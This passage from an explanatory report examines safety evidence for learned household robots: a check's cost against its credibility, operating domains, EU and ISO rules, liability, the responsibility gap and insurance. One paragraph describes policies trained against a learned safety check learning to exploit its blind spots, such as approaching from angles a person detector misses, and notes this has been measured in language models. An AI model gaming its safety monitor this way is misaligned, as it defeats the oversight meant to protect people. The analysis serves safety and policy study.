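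| Simulation, clean | 70% | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Simulation, cluttered | 75% | 92% | 52% | 78% |
| Real robot, clean | 68% | 85% | 62% | 86% |
| Real robot, cluttered | 65% | 86% | 60% | 83% |

In tests that combined unfamiliar starting positions, pushes during the run and new distracting objects, the real robot's success rate in the uncluttered setting rose from 42% to 84% with Crossway and from 45% to 83% with Diffusion Policy.

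According to the accompanying text, both policies stayed above 86% in simulated clutter, but Crossway achieved only 78% to 80% in the main results. A second set of results lists 86% for what appears to be the same condition. Some of the real-robot rates also don't correspond to a whole number of runs, since 62% of 30 runs would be 18.6. These discrepancies don't cancel improvements of 20 points or more, but they make the exact figures uncertain.

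The larger problem is the claim of an "execution guarantee". Ahmed and colleagues define it first as achieving the policy's highest attainable success rate, and elsewhere as certainly reaching the goal if the robot stays in the set. The real robot failed in about one run in seven, so the experiments support at most the first, weaker definition. They argue for the second on the grounds that the policy receives familiar views throughout the set, but a policy can recognise a cup and still grip it badly. They acknowledge that their method doesn't model whether a grasp will work.

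The published mathematics also contains errors. The safe set is defined as all states where $h$ is at least zero, but $h$ is the product of two scores that are never negative, so the set includes every state. The condition for the recovery controller limits how fast $h$ may rise, whereas a filter has to limit how fast it falls. The software presumably uses a positive threshold and the correct sign, since the robot did improve, but the published proof doesn't establish the guarantee.

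This kind of safe set keeps the robot where its policy tends to succeed, but a person's hand could be inside that region. The table-clearing robot would need a separate filter to protect people.

### Cheap checks and credible checks

Filters, detectors and failure monitors all check what a robot is doing or is about to do. Wan and colleagues sort the methods in their survey by where the assessment comes from: people, written rules and proofs, trained networks, or signals from inside the policy, such as its uncertainty. They compare these four groups and find that checks that use fewer resources and happen earlier are less credible. A person who watches a finished run can see whether the table is clear, but this takes a lot of human effort. The policy's own confidence takes almost no extra computation and is available before each movement, but it can be high even when the movement is a mistake.

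This finding rests mostly on reasoning about how the methods work. The survey does not rate them on a common scale, and it reports no experiment that compares all four sources on the same runs. Some measurements fit the pattern. One trained judge was eight percentage points less accurate on video generated by a neural network than on recordings of real robots, and leading vision-language models have classified a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success.

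Evidence for the safety of learned checks is weakest when the policy is trained with the check in place. High average accuracy is not enough, because training can push the policy toward the rare cases that the check gets wrong. If a safety filter's detector misses people seen from above, a policy rewarded for speed may learn to approach from that angle. Researchers have measured this effect in language models, but Wan and colleagues found no comparable measurement for learned checks on robots.

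Written rules are a partial exception to the trade-off. Zhong and colleagues' filter takes 14 milliseconds per decision and checks each movement before the robot makes it, yet a fixed rule like this can support a proof. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that such checks need little computation and offer the strongest guarantees in their survey, provided that the robot's state is known and the model is accurate. The main effort comes earlier, when engineers have to measure the brakes, model the arm and find a reliable way to locate people.

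## What a manufacturer can promise and who answers for the rest

A robot that stops in 35 centimetres on a dry floor may need more distance on a wet one, and a failure rate measured in city kitchens may underestimate failures in farmhouses. A manufacturer therefore has to tell buyers the conditions under which its evidence holds, which are called the operating domain. For the table-clearing robot, the manual might list an indoor kitchen, a dry and level floor, a table 70 to 80 centimetres high, and ordinary household lighting.

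### What a list of conditions leaves out

Such a list identifies the permitted kitchens, but an average failure rate also depends on how common each kind is. If the operating domain permits dim kitchens, the policy that fails more often in them can have an average failure rate of 5% or 17%, depending on how many homes are dim, and a household whose kitchen is always dim faces 32%. If the promise has to hold for every mix of permitted kitchens, the manufacturer can't promise a failure rate lower than the rate in the worst kind. It can avoid this limit by stating which homes its average covers, such as those on its customer list, or by publishing separate rates for dim and bright kitchens.

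A kitchen can also meet every listed condition and still be unlike anything in the data. A folding table 75 centimetres high meets the manual's conditions, although no training kitchen had one. Unfamiliar combinations are harder to notice. Suppose one home in ten is dim, one in 20 has a glass tabletop and one in 25 has a mirror beside the table. If these features are independent, one home in 5,000 has all three, and there is an 82% chance that none of the 1,000 training kitchens does. The data probably contain dozens of examples of each feature. But π0.5's results on combined shifts showed that a policy can cope with two difficulties separately and fail when they occur together.

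The manufacturer might try to narrow the operating domain until it matches the data, for instance by forbidding candles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety rules for machinery, limits this strategy. It defines intended use as use that follows the instructions, but it also requires manufacturers to design for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use against the instructions that results from readily predictable human behaviour. Somebody will leave a lit candle on the table, so the manufacturer has to consider candles even if the manual forbids them. The manufacturer must also estimate the probability and severity of an injury, and a list of operating conditions doesn't provide either estimate.

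### What the rules ask of learned behaviour

Safety rules for robots mostly require functions that work in a fixed way. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the British edition of ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots. It covers functions that limit a robot's speed, stopping time and stopping distance, and prescribes how to measure the last two. A braking filter needs these quantities. None of the standard's clause headings mentions machine learning. A robot with a learned policy could presumably comply if fixed functions kept it within the limits, but the standard applies only to workplaces that exclude the public, where the operators are working adults.

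A robot that balances on two legs needs different rules because it may fall over when an emergency stop cuts its power. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers such machines. It too excludes homes, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots and whose revision extends to service robots more generally. Oitzman (2025) reported in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* that the leader of an expert group expected the standards for humanoids to take another 18 to 36 months. They would then arrive between March 2027 and September 2028, but Figure has already tried its humanoids in unfamiliar homes.

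The European machinery rules create a special category for safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must assess products in this category. The requirement covers only learned systems that ensure safety. If a laser scanner and a fixed braking rule protect people from the table-clearing robot, its policy network may not need this assessment, but a learned person detector could. The European Union didn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the category includes a detector that learned from examples but stopped learning before it was sold.

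The same rules set requirements for the control system:

- The manufacturer fixes the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning.
- A robot with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times.
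- Such a robot must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and someone must keep these data for a year.

Some of the rules' wording amounts to a promise about every input. Errors in the control logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations", and the machine must not drop anything it holds. No finite number of tests could establish that a robot carrying wine glasses meets these requirements. However, where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the rules require the design to come as close to it as possible. They set no maximum failure rate and no level of confidence.

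The rules count a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it. A planned retraining of the policy therefore falls outside the definition, even though it would invalidate the statistical calibration of the robot's requests for help.

These rules may not apply to the household version of the robot. They exclude household appliances for domestic use that come under the European directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A court or regulator might class a table-clearing robot as such an appliance, but the exclusion would not cover a version built for restaurants.

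In July 2026 the European Union also changed its AI Act so that most of the duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, reflecting the Act's provisions on matters such as data quality, quality management, record-keeping and monitoring after sale. KAN, a German occupational-safety commission, describes the change in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, expects in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers will in principle not need a second assessment under the AI Act.

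The part of the Act that the Commission must carry over obliges the provider of a high-risk system to declare its accuracy in the instructions for use, which comes close to the user manual that Marino and Tamburrini had in mind. If the Commission keeps this duty for machines, manuals for some learning robots will have to include an accuracy figure. That figure is still only a measurement, like Sunday's 99.1% for folding garments, unless the manufacturer also states a confidence level and the homes to which the figure applies.

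Engineers are drafting ISO/IEC TS 22440, a document on AI in safety-critical systems. Jelizaveta Konstantinova, who sits on a robotics committee of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, described a session about it at a 2026 robotics conference. The draft calls for statistical evaluation with explicit confidence levels and representative data, and for monitors that detect declining performance during use. Konstantinova contrasts this with ISO 10218-1, which relies on predictable behaviour, and thinks the new document should extend the older standard. Under the draft, the manufacturer must still show that its data are representative.

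The rules differ in their dates and in the kind of evidence they demand:

| Rule | Date | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1, industrial robots | European edition of March 2025 | Fixed safety functions, with tests |
| ISO 25785-1, self-balancing industrial robots | Committee draft in June 2026 | Not yet final |
| ISO 13482, personal care and service robots | 2014 edition, with a revision | Fixed safety functions and a risk assessment |
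| EU machinery rules | Apply from 20 January 2027 | Fixed safety limits and a documented risk assessment |
| AI requirements within the machinery rules | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Mainly documented processes, with details left to the Commission |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, AI in safety-critical systems | Draft in 2026 | A statistical claim with a confidence level |

### The responsibility gap

A manufacturer can follow all these rules and its robot may still scald a guest. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to hold responsible for such an injury. Marino and Tamburrini reconstruct his argument in roughly these steps:

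1. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do in its normal surroundings, so they can't choose their own actions on the basis of a prediction.
2. None of them therefore has full control over the chain of events that leads from building and using the robot to an injury.
3. A person is responsible only for what that person controls.
4. So none of them is responsible for the injury.
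5. Nobody else can be responsible either, which leaves a *responsibility gap*.

Marino and Tamburrini have themselves argued for much of the first step, but they reject the third as a general rule. In their view, control may be necessary for moral responsibility, but courts have long made people pay for harm they didn't control. Parents may have to pay for damage their children cause if they failed to educate or supervise them, even when no clear causal chain links the parents to the event. Pet owners and factory owners can be liable in similar ways. Producers can be liable on the even weaker ground that whoever profits from an activity should also bear its costs.

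In these examples, the parent resembles an owner who teaches a robot careless habits, and the producer resembles the robot's manufacturer. Marino and Tamburrini say that in both cases society has to decide which kinds of damage it can tolerate and who should compensate the victims, but doesn't have to find someone who foresaw the accident.

This seems right about compensation, but it doesn't establish that anyone deserves blame. Marino and Tamburrini don't claim that it does. They say the alleged gap concerns only moral responsibility.

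### Compensation under the new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) largely follows the model of the producer. It covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026, including software. A manufacturer must compensate people for injuries and damage to private property caused by a *defective* product, meaning one that doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

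Suppose the table-clearing robot tips a teapot over a guest. The guest has to prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but needn't show that anyone could have predicted the movement or explain what happened inside the policy network. A court must presume a defect if the guest shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use, or that the robot didn't comply with a safety rule meant to prevent such injuries. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the guest shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may try to rebut each presumption.

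A manufacturer can remain liable for what a robot learns after the sale. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect was caused by software under its control. The European Union treats a product as under the manufacturer's control if, among other things, the manufacturer can supply software updates. Matthias's idea of control required the ability to foresee what the robot will do, whereas this legal test concerns the ability to change it. A manufacturer can usually replace a policy overnight even if it can't predict the robot's next movement.

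Matthias's first premise could also support another defence. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It might argue that no known method could have revealed how its network would treat a candle on a mat. That argument looks weak, because anyone could have put a candle on a mat and watched what the robot did. It would be stronger for a failure that needs a rare combination of conditions, since testers can't try every combination. The defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what this manufacturer tested, and that includes knowledge gained while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. Once a first accident reveals the fault, the defence will be hard to use for later accidents with the same robots.

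Stating an honest failure rate in the manual doesn't remove liability either, because no contract can exclude or limit liability to the injured person. But a court does consider the instructions when it decides what safety people may expect. A warning that the robot drops one glass in 1,000 might make a broken glass less surprising to the robot's owner. The warning would matter less for a guest who never saw the manual.

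These rules make the manufacturer pay only for harm from defective robots, so some victims will still receive nothing under them. If a robot is as safe as people are entitled to expect and still hurts someone, the victim has to rely on other national laws or on insurance. The rules don't set an acceptable failure rate, so the courts will have to decide how much of the remaining risk falls on households. Marino and Tamburrini's reply shows that the law can assign every loss to someone, but European law has so far assigned only part of the loss to manufacturers.

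### Whether a failure rate is enough for blame

Philosophers still disagree about moral responsibility, and Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute about what responsibility is. On one view, people are responsible if they have certain capacities, such as knowledge and control, whatever others think of them. On the other, which goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 work, the practice of holding one another responsible determines who is responsible.

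Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff, who wrote about autonomous weapons, take the first view and conclude that there is a gap. Sparrow argues that programmers can't answer for results they could "neither control nor predict". Roff accepts that programmers have a duty of care, but thinks they can be blamed only if they had some knowledge that the wrongful act would occur. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh take the second view and see no gap. Tigard argues that people can adapt their practices of blaming and demanding answers to new machines, and Coeckelbergh emphasises what people owe those affected by the technology.

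Johannes Himmelreich's reply bears most directly on learned robots because he accepts that responsibility requires control. He argues that a military commander may have no control over a particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes, but does control the *risk* of that harm. The robot's manufacturer likewise controls the risk that a guest gets scalded, because it chooses whether to sell the robot, whether to add a safety filter, and how many kitchens to test it in. This undermines the second step of Matthias's argument, because a manufacturer that can't predict the robot's individual movements loses control over individual accidents but still controls how often accidents happen.

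A known failure rate can also give a manufacturer the knowledge that Roff asks for. Suppose the manufacturer knows that its policy scalds someone in one run in 10,000. If it sells 1,000 robots and each clears one table a day, it should expect about 37 scalds a year, and the chance of a year without any is practically zero. The manufacturer then knows that its robots will injure people, although it can't predict which runs will do so or whom they will hurt.

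An upper limit on the scald rate is less informative than the rate itself. After 1,000 runs without a scald, the true rate could be 0.3% or zero, so the manufacturer knows only that scalds remain possible. That still seems enough to make it responsible for the decision to sell, since it chose to expose people to a risk it had not ruled out.

A manufacturer can be responsible for a decision without being to blame for it. Carmakers also know that some of their cars will kill people, and few people would blame them for every death. Blame depends on what the manufacturer did with what it knew. If it left out a cheap filter that would have prevented most scalds, or concealed its test results, the guest has good reason to blame it. If it took every reasonable precaution and told buyers about the remaining risk, there may be nobody to blame, even though the injury was statistically foreseeable.

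John Danaher describes a related problem, the *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but there is no suitable target. Compensation doesn't remove that wish. Steven Kraaijeveld replies that the wish is a poor guide to who deserves punishment, so leaving it unsatisfied is not in itself an injustice. His reply seems sound, but a manufacturer should still expect angry customers after an accident, even if it has paid in full. Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether the gap exists, but they complain that the debate has mostly concerned weapons and cars in general terms, without examining what particular systems can do.

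### Insurance and licences

An insurer needs to know how much failures will cost on average, but not which run will fail. With one run a day, Policy A, which only chips plates, causes about €37 of harm a year, and Policy B, which occasionally scalds someone, causes about €3,700. The insurer can't tell from 1,000 runs without a failure which of the two it is covering, and that record is consistent with losses as high as about €110,000 per robot per year.

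Even an accurate average may not be enough, because insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a separate 1% chance of causing €100,000 of harm in a year. The insurer expects to pay €1 million, and the actual total will probably be within a few hundred thousand euros of that. If instead there is a 1% chance each year that a faulty software update makes every robot cause €100,000 of harm, the average is still €1 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €100 million in the other. Robots that run the same policy and receive the same updates carry some of this shared risk, which a single robot's failure rate doesn't measure.

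Someone who grants licences needs to know more than the cost. When the European Union decides which machines need stricter assessment, it considers how severe and reversible an injury would be, how many people it could affect, how often they are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. A failure rate doesn't measure most of these factors. Marino and Tamburrini add that society must ask who benefits from learning robots and whether access to them is fair. They want engineers to estimate the risks, but a wider group to set the rules on acceptable damage and compensation.

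A regulator could allow testing in stages, starting with 3,000 supervised runs. If none caused a scald, that would support a limit of one scald in 1,000 runs, provided that the homes were a random sample of those the manufacturer wants to serve. The regulator could then allow 30,000 runs, which would support a limit of one in 10,000 if they too caused none. But if the true rate were at the first limit, about 30 people would be scalded during the second stage. The regulator could stop the trial after the first few injuries, or require a safety filter from the start, but it would have to decide beforehand how many scalds to accept for the sake of the evidence.
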